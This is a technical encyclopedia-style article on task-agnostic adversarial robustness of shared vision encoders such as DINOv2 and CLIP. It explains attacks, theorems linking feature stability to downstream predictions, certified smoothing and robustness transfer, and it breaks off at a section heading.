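# Task-agnostic robustness of foundation-model features

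## Shared encoders, adversarial images and the case for protecting features

Task-agnostic robustness is the ability of an image encoder to give nearly the same output for an image after someone has altered the image to disrupt that output, whatever task the output is later used for. An encoder is a neural network that turns an image into features, which are vectors of numbers summarising what the image contains. Training a good encoder takes many images and a lot of computing, so most developers download someone else's and add a small model of their own, called a head. The head turns the features into an answer for one task, such as a category, a depth map or an outline of every object. Large pretrained models that people adapt in this way to many uses are called foundation models. One altered image can disrupt every head that uses the same encoder, so researchers have asked whether hardening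 the encoder once could protect all the heads together.

### One encoder, many heads

Most of these encoders are vision transformers, a design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted from language models. The network cuts the image into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of pixel values, and maps that list to a vector with a learned linear projection. An image of H by W pixels with patches of side P gives HW/P² patches, so a 224 by 224 image with 14-pixel patches gives 256. The network puts a learned vector called the class token, which corresponds to no particular spot in the image, at the front of this sequence. It then adds position information to every vector and passes the sequence through many layers of self-attention, which mixes each vector with all the others.

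The encoder's final features are one patch token for each small square and a class token that serves as a summary of the whole image. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that developers can also pass the patch tokens to modules that combine images with text, because these tokens keep their place in the grid. Attention is global, so each patch token can also reflect other parts of the image, and a change to the pixels in one corner can shift tokens anywhere.

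DINOv2 is the encoder that turns up most often in this literature. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained it on 142 million images with no labels or captions, aiming at features that would work for any task without further training of the encoder. Part of the training objective concerns the class token, which has to agree across different crops of one image. Another part concerns the patch tokens, which the network has to predict for patches hidden from it. Both kinds of token therefore carry usable information, and different heads draw on different ones:

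- The classification head is a single linear layer over the class token, sometimes with the average of the patch tokens joined to it.
- The segmentation head, whose job is to assign every pixel to a class, applies a linear layer to each patch token separately. This yields a coarse grid of scores (32 by 32, say), which an interpolation step stretches to the full 512 by 512 pixels.
- The depth head joins the class token to each patch token, enlarges the grid fourfold and scores 256 distance bins at each position.

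These conventions vary. Oquab and colleagues' stronger heads take tokens from four layers of the encoder instead of only the last. In some tests in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) also gave the segmentation head the class token. The successor model, *DINOv3* (2025), again puts linear layers for segmentation and depth on frozen patch outputs. The choice of tokens matters for robustness because a defence that stabilises the class token may not protect a head that takes patch tokens.

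*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million image-text pairs. Training places each image close to its own text in a shared space and far from mismatched texts. To build a classifier for a new task, a user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and runs the phrases through the text encoder. The resulting vectors act as the weights of a linear classification head, so the head needs no training images.

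Systems that caption images and answer questions about them, such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, also use the same image encoder with its weights frozen. In each, a learned connection feeds CLIP's features to a large language model. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust CLIP* that CLIP's classifier depends only on the direction of the feature vector, whereas the language models also receive its length. A change in length alone would therefore leave the classifier's answer unchanged but could still garble a caption.

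Linear probing trains only a linear head on a frozen encoder, while full fine-tuning also updates the encoder's weights. Fine-tuning usually gives better accuracy, but Radford and colleagues preferred linear probes for judging an encoder because fine-tuning adapts the features to each dataset and can hide the failings of the original ones. A linear layer can do little to compensate for poor features. The choice matters even more for the argument about shared protection, because the tasks no longer share one encoder after full fine-tuning.

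Classification is scored by accuracy, and segmentation by mean intersection over union (mIoU). mIoU is the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region of a class, divided by the number in either, averaged over classes. Higher is better, up to a perfect score of 1 (or 100 on a percentage scale). Depth estimation is scored by the root mean square error of the predicted distances, where lower is better.

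### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered very slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. For a classifier with a score $f_k$ for each class k, an image z is an adversarial version of the image x with true label y if

$$\arg\max_k f_k(z) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|z - x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon.$$

The second condition caps the change in any pixel value at ε, the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the common budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value by at most 8 levels, about 3 per cent of the range. Budgets vary from paper to paper (Schlarmann and colleagues use 2/255 and 4/255), so a robustness figure means very little without its budget. Some experimenters also cap the total distortion. Pulfer and colleagues, for example, aim for a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, equivalent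 to a root-mean-square change of about 2.5 levels.

Attackers mostly find such images with projected gradient descent. The attacker starts from the original image, often with a little random noise added, and computes how a tiny change in each pixel value would affect some quantity, typically the model's error. The attacker then changes every pixel value by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the error, pulls any value that has moved outside the budget back to its limit, and repeats. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) uses 20 steps of 2/255 each under a budget of 8/255. Without the limit, a pixel value that moved in the same direction at every step would change by five times the budget.

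Adversarial training turns the attack into a lesson. In the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the trainer looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where S is the set of allowed perturbations and L is the loss, a measure of error. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice the trainer attacks each batch of images with the current model and then updates the weights on the attacked images instead of the clean ones.

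Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images, and robust accuracy is accuracy on attacked ones. Researchers can measure clean accuracy directly on a test set, but measured robust accuracy depends as much on the attack as on the model, because a better attack might have caused more errors. Mądry and colleagues conjectured, with supporting evidence, that projected gradient descent comes close to the best that any gradient-based attack can do, but it is still safest to treat measured robust accuracy as an upper bound on the true value.

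### What the attacker aims at, and what the attacker knows

An encoder f and a head h together produce the answer h(f(x)) for an input x. A task-specific attack tries to make this answer wrong. It uses the head and the task's loss ℓ to choose a perturbation δ that maximises ℓ(h(f(x+δ)), y), where y is the correct answer. For segmentation, Kowalczuk and colleagues use a variant that concentrates on pixels the model still classifies correctly in its early steps and weighs all pixels about equally in later ones. For depth estimation, they maximise the error in predicted distance.

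A feature-space attack maximises the distance the features move, ‖f(x+δ) − f(x)‖. It does not use the head, and the attacker needs no label or knowledge of what the features are for. Some versions measure the angle between the old and new features instead. Papers also call such attacks task-agnostic or downstream-agnostic, and Kowalczuk and colleagues call theirs EmbedAttack. The attacker still has to choose which tokens to move, however, and that choice can use a little knowledge of the task. Kowalczuk and colleagues target the class token for classification and the patch tokens for segmentation or depth.

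Feature-space and task-specific attacks can favor different perturbations. Suppose a linear head separates two classes by the sign of a weighted sum w·z of the features z. A large change in z perpendicular to w leaves the prediction unchanged, while a small change along w can flip it. A feature-space attacker looks for the largest change in z and a task-specific attacker looks for the most damaging one, and in a space of several hundred dimensions these need not coincide. An encoder trained to resist the first attacker may therefore still be vulnerable to the second.

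Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the defence. Encoders such as DINOv2 are public, so an attacker can download the original weights even if a developer has added protection to their own copy. In a public-copy attack, the attacker computes the altered image on the unprotected public encoder and hopes that it also works on the protected system. In a defence-aware attack, the attacker knows every part of the defence and computes the altered image on the protected system itself.

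Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, provide a clear example of the public-copy setting. Their defence appends a few learned vectors to the transformer's input sequence, and the developer keeps those vectors secret. They test it with attacks on the features, on classification and on segmentation, all computed without the secret vectors. They call the attacks white-box, the usual term for an attacker with full knowledge, because the attacker knows all the weights of the underlying model. But the attacker does not know the secret vectors, which is the knowledge that matters when judging this defence.

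Mądry and colleagues made a related distinction between white-box attacks and transfer attacks, in which the attacker knows only such things as the rough architecture and the training data. A public-copy attacker falls between the two, with access to the exact original weights but not the modification. Defending against such an attacker is useful because many real attackers would start from the public weights, but the defense works only while the modification stays secret.

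Feature-space and task-specific attacks can each be either public-copy or defence-aware. To assess a claim that a defence "works", readers therefore need to know which type of attack it was tested against under both distinctions.

### The argument for hardening the encoder

Sharing an encoder concentrates risk. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes a foundation model adapted to many applications as a single point of failure for all of them. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) considers the extreme case, in which a whole field builds on one or a few such models and their flaws could cause failures across the field at once. For example, an attacker working on one public encoder might produce a single image that misleads a classifier, a depth estimator and a captioning system belonging to three unrelated companies.

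Concentration can also help the defender. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) lists the single point of failure among the risks and, a few lines later, the chance that adapted models inherit robustness from the model beneath them. A hardened encoder, meaning one that somebody has modified or retrained so that its features change little under attack, would be a single point of repair. The reasoning runs as follows:

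1. Every head receives the image only in the form of features.
2. Within the perturbation budget, no alteration moves the hardened encoder's features by more than a little.
3. A well-behaved head gives nearly the same answer for nearly the same features.

So no perturbation within the budget changes the answer of any well-behaved head, and hardening the encoder once protects every task, including future ones. Studies of fine-tuning bear on premise 1, feature-space attacks on hardened encoders test premise 2, and theorems state premise 3 precisely. Task-specific attacks test the conclusion directly. Comparisons with task-by-task hardening show whether hardening the shared encoder is worthwhile.

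Premise 1 is true by construction when the encoder stays frozen, provided that "the features" means all of the heads' inputs. A guarantee about the last layer doesn't cover a head that takes input from four layers. Full fine-tuning breaks the premise more thoroughly, because each task then has its own encoder, and nobody has hardened the fine-tuned version.

The problem with premise 2 lies in the words "no alteration" and "a little". The sensitivity score is the average, over a set of images, of the largest feature movement that an attacker can cause within the budget. Researchers estimate it by running attacks, so a stronger attack may find a larger movement. The average can also be low while some images remain vulnerable. What counts as "a little" depends on the head. A shift that is harmless to a head that tells cats from lorries could cause errors in one that tells two breeds of terrier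 apart, if the features of the two breeds lie close together.

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) makes the idea of a well-behaved head precise for linear heads. The size of the head's weights limits how much a change in the features can change its output, and the loss must be Lipschitz, meaning that there is a limit to how fast it can grow as the output changes. Large weights magnify small changes in the features, so the same encoder can be safe with one head and unsafe with another. These conditions for linear heads do not cover a seven-billion-parameter language model of the kind that LLaVA attaches to CLIP, which is a head only in a loose sense.

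A practical defence must also keep the features useful, which the three premises do not require. An encoder that gave the same vector for every image would have perfectly stable features but would be useless. Schlarmann and colleagues therefore train the encoder so that its features for an attacked image stay close to the *original* encoder's features for the clean image. If the training succeeds, the features are stable under attack and remain compatible with existing heads, so a developer could swap in the hardened encoder without retraining anything downstream. However, adversarial training normally reduces accuracy on clean images, and with a shared encoder this affects every task, including those that would never have been attacked.

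## What stable features guarantee for any task

The case for hardening an encoder assumes that a well-behaved head gives nearly the same answer for nearly the same features. Nern and colleagues prove two theorems that make this assumption precise for linear heads, one about average loss and one about single predictions. In both, f(x) is the encoder's features for an image x, and W is the head's weight matrix, with one row W_k for each class k. The head gives class k the score, or logit, s_k(x) = W_k · f(x) and predicts the class with the highest logit.

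### Two theorems about linear heads

Let 𝓛 be the head's average loss on unaltered images, and 𝓛_adv its average loss when an attacker chooses the most damaging perturbation within the budget for each image. The first theorem limits the difference between them. If the images x₁, …, xₙ are independent draws from the same source, then with probability at least 1 − ρ

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}-\mathcal{L}\;\leq\; N(W)\,C_1\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|f(x_i+\delta)-f(x_i)\|_2\;+\;C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}.$$

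The symbols have the following meanings:

- δ is the perturbation and ε the budget. The average of the n maxima is the sensitivity score. It involves no head and no labels.
- C₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which is the most that the loss can rise per unit of change in the logits.
- N(W) measures the size of the head's weights. Its form depends on how C₁ measures a change in the logits. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, C₁ is 2 and N(W) is the length of the longest row of W. For a regression head whose loss is the distance between prediction and truth, C₁ is 1 and N(W) is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights.
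- C₂ is the largest value the loss can take, and ρ is the chance that the n images are so unrepresentative that the inequality fails.

The last term covers sampling error and is usually small. With 10,000 images and ρ = 0.05, it is about 0.014 times C₂. It requires a head that was fixed before the images were drawn, so a developer can't reuse the head's training images. The term disappears if the claim is only about one particular set of images.

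In the proof, a perturbation moves the features by a vector Δ, which changes logit k by W_k · Δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this change is at most the length of W_k times the length of Δ. The loss then rises by at most C₁ times the change in the logits. For cross-entropy, C₁ is 2 because an attack can lower the correct class's logit while raising the others.

A task-specific attacker can't move the features further than the maximum possible within the budget. The score averages this maximum, so it can limit attacks on every task even though it is defined without any task. Some hardened encoders have still failed badly against task-specific attacks. The theorem allows this when the remaining movement is too large for the head.

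How large is too large is the subject of the second theorem. Let y be the class that the head predicts for x. No perturbation within the budget changes that prediction if

$$\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\;<\;\min_{j\neq y}\frac{s_y(x)-s_j(x)}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}.$$

The numerator is the logit gap, the amount by which the logit of class y exceeds that of another class j. Moving the features by Δ changes this gap by (W_y − W_j) · Δ, whose magnitude is at most ‖W_y − W_j‖ times the length of Δ. If that product is smaller than the gap, class y stays ahead of class j. The right-hand side is the distance in feature space from f(x) to the nearest boundary between the predicted class and another class. The guarantee holds whether or not the prediction is correct.

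### Two tasks on the same features

Suppose an attacker can move the features of an image by at most 1.0, and two companies have each put a two-class linear head on the encoder. In both heads, the difference between the two rows of weights has length 2. The first head gives its predicted class a lead of 3, so its threshold is 3/2 = 1.5. This is more than 1.0, so the prediction is safe. The second head's lead is 1.2, so its threshold is 0.6 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

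A movement of 1.0 can change either lead by at most 2. The first head would still have a lead of 1 after the worst possible attack, while the second could end up 0.8 behind. The theorem can't show whether any perturbation moves the features in the direction needed to do this to the second head. The encoder, the image and the largest movement are the same in both cases, so no single value of feature movement is safe for all tasks.

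The factor N(W) in the first theorem is a reason to keep the head's weights small. When Nern and colleagues penalized large weights, the longest row of one head shrank from 4.4 to 2.1, and the gap between attacked and clean loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46. But a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean fewer wrong answers under attack. Halving every weight halves both the lead and the length of W_y − W_j, which leaves the threshold in the second theorem unchanged.

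### Segmentation needs a limit for every patch

The proof of the second theorem carries over to segmentation with little change. Each patch p has its own token f_p(x), and the head applies the same W to every token. Interpolation then gives each pixel u a weighted average of the logits of nearby patches:

$$s^u_k(x)=\sum_p a_{up}\,W_k\cdot f_p(x),\qquad a_{up}\geq 0,\quad \sum_p a_{up}=1.$$

With bilinear interpolation, at most four patches have a weight above zero for any one pixel. If an attack moves token p by Δ_p, the lead of class y over class j at pixel u changes by the weighted average of (W_y − W_j) · Δ_p. That average can't exceed ‖W_y − W_j‖ times the largest movement of any token. Pixel u therefore keeps its class if, for every perturbation within the budget,

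$$\max_p\|\Delta_p\|_2\;<\;\min_{j\neq y}\frac{s^u_y(x)-s^u_j(x)}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}.$$

A sensitivity score for segmentation should record the largest movement of any token, because the average over patches can be small even when one token moves a lot. Suppose an attack on a grid of 32 by 32 patches (1,024 tokens) moves one token by 10 and leaves the rest unchanged. The average movement is just under 0.01, but a pixel that is beside that patch and has a threshold of 1.5 may well change class. An attacker who maximises the average may not find the largest movement.

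If the head uses bicubic interpolation, some of the weights are negative, so their absolute values sum to more than 1, and the calculation must multiply the movement by that sum. If the head also takes the class token, the calculation must use the movement of the joined vector, so a shift in the class token adds to the movement at every pixel in the image.

A guarantee for a whole segmentation map is close to impossible. Where a roof meets the sky, the interpolated lead of "roof" over "sky" has to pass through zero somewhere between the two patches. Pixels near that line have thresholds near zero, so any movement could flip some of them. The criterion can realistically provide only a count of the safe pixels.

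### How tight the bounds are

Nern and colleagues tested both theorems on two public, adversarially trained encoders, one trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and the other on ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They trained ordinary linear heads for three new tasks: CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (natural and city scenes). They then attacked each head's loss and, separately, the features. The attack budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder but 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder, so the two groups of rows in the table below aren't directly comparable.

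| Encoder trained on | Task | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images meeting the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

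Every image that met the criterion kept its prediction under attack, as the second theorem guarantees, but most of the robust images did not meet it. On CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 encoder, the head withstood the attack on 42.2 per cent of images, while only 13.4 per cent of images met the criterion (11.3 per cent in a repeat of the experiment). Failing the criterion is therefore weak evidence that an image is vulnerable.

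The first theorem gives an even looser limit. On CIFAR-10, the sensitivity score was 0.98 and the longest row of the head's weights had length 4.4, so with C₁ = 2 the loss could rise by as much as 8.6. The measured rise was 0.74, from a clean loss of 0.82. A classifier that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of only 2.3, so a head could do far worse than guessing and still be within the limit. Across the six combinations of encoder and task, the limit was between 12 and 55 times the measured rise.

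A smaller regression test showed a similar pattern. The experimenters trained encoders to predict the orientation of simple drawn shapes, then added linear heads for orientation, scale, horizontal position and vertical position. Under a budget of 16/255, the adversarially trained encoder scored 2.29 and the ordinary one 23.80. The score of 2.29 was a valid upper bound on the damage to all four heads. After adjustment for the size of the heads' weights, the loss gaps on the adversarially trained encoder were only 0.02 to 0.10.

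Much of the slack comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step, which is exact only when the features move straight along the direction that separates two classes. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, provide some evidence that direction matters in practice. For eight encoders with linear heads, they divided the average change in the logits' direction by the average change in the features' direction. This ratio explained 56 to 85 per cent of the variation in lost accuracy, depending on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, SwAV had a ratio of 3.1 and lost 79 per cent of its accuracy, while SimCLR had a ratio of 1.5 and lost 58 per cent. Eight encoders is a small sample, and the attack took a single step, so a stronger attack might produce a different ranking.

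Nern and colleagues estimated the left-hand side of the criterion, the largest movement, with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. A stronger attack might find larger movements and remove some images from the 13.4 per cent. Although the theorems are proved, that percentage is not certified, because it depends on the attack used.

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, replace the attack with a provable limit. Their encoder adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times and averages the resulting features, after scaling each feature vector to length 1. Let Ŝ(x) be a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when noise of standard deviation σ changes the direction of the features less. (It is half of one plus the average cosine similarity between noisy and clean features.) Then, for any perturbation of total length at most ε,

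$$\cos\big(\hat f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)\;\geq\;2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat S(x))-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where f̂ is the averaged encoder and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The result holds when Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(x)) is greater than ε/σ. With Ŝ = 0.95, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, for instance, the cosine similarity can't fall below about 0.75.

The certified budgets are very small. For CLIP with σ = 0.5 and added modules that counteract the noise, the similarity provably stayed above 0.5 for perturbations up to an average length of 0.455. By comparison, changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, gives a perturbation of length about 12. Here too the proof is conservative. Xia and colleagues certified less than 1 per cent of images at a length of 0.75, but their strongest attack failed to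 push the similarity below 0.5 for 98 per cent of images at a length of 2.

A similarity of 0.5 is also a much lower bar than an unchanged answer. For heads that compare an image with text by cosine similarity, as CLIP does, Xia and colleagues derive the similarity needed to keep the best text t_y ahead of a rival t_k:

$$\gamma=\sqrt{1-\frac{(a_y-a_k)^2}{2(1-\rho_{yk})}},$$

where a_y and a_k are the image's similarities to the two texts and ρ_yk is the similarity of the texts to each other. This is the second theorem again in terms of angles, because the length of t_y − t_k is √(2(1 − ρ_yk)). Suppose the best text leads by 0.05 and the two texts have a similarity of 0.8. The attacked features must then keep a similarity above 0.997 to the clean ones for the proof to apply.

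### Stability that comes from shrinking the features

The sensitivity score has no natural unit, so an encoder can get a better score without becoming more robust. In the two-task example, dividing all the features by ten and multiplying the heads' weights by ten leaves the logits unchanged, so every prediction stays the same on both clean and attacked images. The score improves tenfold because the largest movement falls from 1.0 to 0.1, but the first head's threshold also falls, from 1.5 to 0.15.

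Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022) point out in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* that training can exploit this loophole. If a developer penalises the distance between clean and attacked features, the encoder can reduce the penalty by shrinking all its features, and the next layer can undo the change with larger weights. Comparing raw scores between encoders can be misleading for the same reason. Multiplying the score by N(W) avoids this problem because the two changes cancel, but a developer can do this only after choosing a head.

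Their solution is an encoder that outputs a probability distribution instead of a single vector. For each image x the network gives a mean and a spread, and the head receives a random sample z from the resulting Gaussian p(z|x). They measure feature movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If the head's loss never exceeds M, then

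$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}\;\leq\;\mathcal{L}_{train}+\frac{M}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x')\big)\Big]},$$

where A(x) is the set of altered versions of x within the budget and 𝓛_train is the loss that the head's developer minimises on clean images. The second term contains no labels, so whoever trains the encoder can reduce it before anyone has thought of a task.

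The proof compares the head's average loss under the two distributions. The attack can raise this average only by making some values of z more likely, and the loss on those values is at most M. The average therefore rises by at most M times the amount of probability the attack moves to those values. Pinsker's inequality bounds that amount by the square root of half the KL divergence.

Rescaling the features does not improve this measure. If two Gaussians have the same standard deviation σ in every direction, the KL divergence between them is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². Shrinking the means and σ by the same factor leaves it unchanged. Shrinking only the means reduces it, but also makes the noise larger relative to the features, which raises the loss on clean images.

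The limit on the loss, M, can be restrictive. A developer can enforce it by giving every class a minimum probability, and Nguyen and colleagues use M = 3 as an example, which corresponds to a minimum of about 0.05. With ten classes, these minimums take up half of the total probability. With a hundred classes, M = 3 is impossible, because M has to be at least the logarithm of the number of classes. Once the average KL divergence reaches 2, the added term is as large as M, so the bound adds nothing to the limit already assumed. Encoders that output one fixed vector per image, such as DINOv2 and CLIP, get no guarantee, because the divergence between two different fixed vectors is infinite.

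### When smoothing removes distinctions

Too much stability can also make classes harder to separate. Nguyen and colleagues consider two images of different classes that lie more than ε but less than 2ε apart, so the image halfway between them is within ε of both. Training that pulls each image's features towards those of everything within ε therefore pulls both images' features towards those of the midpoint, and a head may no longer be able to separate them. If the encoder's features move by at most m within the budget, the two images' features can't be more than 2m apart.

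The midpoint problem practically never arises for the labels in four standard image datasets. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest distance between images with different labels in each dataset, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the smallest distance was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031. In the other three datasets, it was also more than twice the usual budget after they removed a few duplicates and very noisy images.

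Yang and colleagues also prove that when classes are this far apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust. Their classifier assigns each image to the class with the closest member. Constructing it requires the labels, so the proof doesn't show how to build an encoder for unspecified tasks.

In practice, smoothing still lowers accuracy. When the head was trained on all the CIFAR-10 labels, the encoder that Nguyen and colleagues trained with their KL penalty had a clean accuracy of 82.3 per cent, compared with 91.3 per cent for the ordinary version. They attribute this kind of loss to the compression of features. But the midpoint argument can't explain it here, because the CIFAR-10 classes are too far apart. Yang and colleagues attribute such losses to current training methods, which either fail to make classifiers smooth enough or generalise poorly from training images to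 new ones. Their explanation fits these numbers better.

The midpoint argument could matter more for a shared encoder than for a classifier of everyday objects. Two X-rays that differ only by a faint shadow might share a label in one task but not in another, and the shadow might change pixel values by less than twice the budget. An encoder that ignores all changes of that size would serve the first task well but the second badly. Yang and colleagues' measurements cover digits and common objects, so they don't show how often such cases occur in finer-grained tasks.

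### What fragile features rule out

The guarantees so far run from stable features to stable predictions. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, prove a result in the other direction, which limits every head that anyone could put on a fragile encoder. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much one can learn about an image from its features. Let I be the mutual information between clean images and their features, and let RV, the representation vulnerability, be the most that an attacker can reduce it by moving each image within the budget. If the task has K equally common classes, then for every head h

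$$\text{robust accuracy of } h\;\leq\;\frac{I-RV+\log 2}{\log K}.$$

The difference I − RV is the information that survives the worst attack. Rescaling the features doesn't change mutual information, so shrinking them doesn't work here either. The theorem covers heads of any shape, including adversarially trained ones. It gives only an upper bound, because features could retain plenty of information about an image without retaining what a given task needs.

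Zhu and colleagues estimated these quantities for CIFAR-10 classifiers, treating each classifier's logits as the features. For ordinary models, almost no information survived the attack, so the ceiling on robust accuracy was log 2 / log 10, or about 30 per cent. Their actual robust accuracy was close to zero. For the best adversarially trained model, the surviving information was 1.08, which gives a ceiling of 77 per cent. The robust models reached about 50 per cent. With 1,000 classes instead of 10, the same 1.08 would allow at most 26 per cent.

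These ceilings rest on a doubtful measurement. An encoder that gives different features to any two different images has, strictly speaking, lost no information, even if the differences are far too small for any practical head to use. Its true mutual information is enormous, and the theorem imposes no limit. Zhu and colleagues used a neural network to estimate mutual information from samples, which can miss information that is present and so make the calculated ceiling too low.

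An experiment in the same paper supports the theorem's conclusion without relying on the estimate. An encoder trained without labels in the usual way and fitted with a two-layer head scored 58.8 per cent on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.2 per cent under attack. Adversarial training of the head alone raised robust accuracy to 15.1 per cent but cut clean accuracy to 29.8 per cent. The same kind of head reached 31.5 per cent robust and 52.3 per cent clean accuracy on an encoder trained to preserve information under attack.

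### Heads with more than one layer

Neither theorem by Nern and colleagues applies to a nonlinear head. The second theorem works because a linear head has flat class boundaries, so a simple formula gives the distance to the nearest boundary. A nonlinear head's boundaries can curve, and one may pass close to an image's features even when the logit gap is wide.

*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of the first theorem to any classification head whose loss rises by at most a constant M_C per unit of feature movement. Its bound multiplies M_C by a quantity that shrinks as the features of clean and attacked images become more alike. For a linear head with cross-entropy loss, M_C is at most twice the length of the longest row of weights. For a deep head, the simplest safe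 value is the product of the corresponding constants of all the layers, so three layers that can each triple a change could together multiply it by 27. Nern and colleagues note that computing the exact constant is intractable for general networks. For a captioning system that feeds CLIP's features to a large language model, the bound may hold but give no usable number.

The KL bound avoids this constant and covers nonlinear heads without modification. Its price is the noisy encoder and the limit on the loss.

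Nonlinear heads aren't necessarily more fragile than linear ones. Zhu and colleagues compared linear and two-layer heads on the same robustly trained encoder. With ordinary training, the linear head had a robust accuracy of 11.0 per cent and the two-layer head 14.1 per cent. Adversarial training raised these to 25.2 and 31.5 per cent. Stopping the ordinary training of the two-layer head at its most robust point gave a robust accuracy of 27.5 per cent, but lowered clean accuracy from 62.5 to 51.6 per cent. Robust accuracy varied almost threefold with the design and training of the head, even though the features were identical.

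The encoder may have less effect on the outcome when the head is larger. Çağatan and colleagues put DeepLabV3+, a segmentation model with several layers of its own, on the same eight kinds of frozen encoder. Attacks had removed 46 to 57 per cent of the encoders' accuracy on ImageNet classification, but they removed 73 to 78 per cent of the mIoU on Pascal VOC segmentation. The encoders that did best on ImageNet had no clear advantage in segmentation. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the attacks mainly exploit the segmentation layers. The same results could arise if the encoders' features for individual regions were all about equally fragile. It is hard to tell which explanation is right without measurements of how far those features moved.

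## Whether robustness learned in pretraining can reach unseen tasks

The bounds for a fixed representation assume that the encoder's features are already stable, so they don't establish whether adversarial training on some tasks gives robustness on others. The question matters because adversarial training is slow. According to figures in Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, training a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with one GPU takes about an hour in the ordinary way and about 20 hours adversarially. If the robustness carries over, one developer could do the adversarial training once for everybody.

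Several theorists have proved, for models much simpler than a real encoder, that robustness learned in pretraining can carry over to unseen tasks. The strongest guarantee is for a transformer that learns each new task from examples in its prompt.

### A family of rotated tasks

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies two-class tasks in which every input has the form

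$$x = y\,U a .$$

Here y is the label, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a is a vector of d numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. U is a random rotation or reflection, drawn anew for each task. The two classes form clouds of the same shape around Uμ and −Uμ. Every task has the same μ and Σ, so a new task differs from the old ones only in how the clouds are oriented.

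The transformer receives N labelled examples and one unlabelled query in its prompt, and the sign of its output is the predicted label. Its weights stay fixed, so it has to learn the task from the examples. This in-context learning replaces training a head. The attacker can change only the query, moving it a distance of at most ε√d. This limit has to be smaller than the length of μ, or the attacker could cancel the difference between the classes.

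Standard pretraining minimises the loss on clean queries from T tasks, and adversarial pretraining minimises it on attacked queries. Kumano judges the resulting model by its excess robust error, which is its error under attack minus the lowest error under attack that any classifier could achieve, even with full knowledge of the task.

The best classifier turns out to be linear, with weights

$$w = U(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu ,$$

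where τ is zero without an attack and grows with the budget. If the features vary independently, feature i gets the weight μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where λᵢ is its variance. On clean data, a faint feature is very useful if it hardly varies. An attacker can easily swamp a faint feature, however, and τ reduces its weight accordingly.

Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and a second has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. The best classifier for clean inputs gives the second feature ten times the weight of the first and has an accuracy of 92 per cent. An attacker with a budget of 0.51 cuts its accuracy to 1.4 per cent. For that budget τ is 1, and the best robust classifier gives the second feature only a fifth of the weight of the first. Its accuracy is 69 per cent under attack and 85 per cent on clean inputs.

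### What adversarial pretraining achieves

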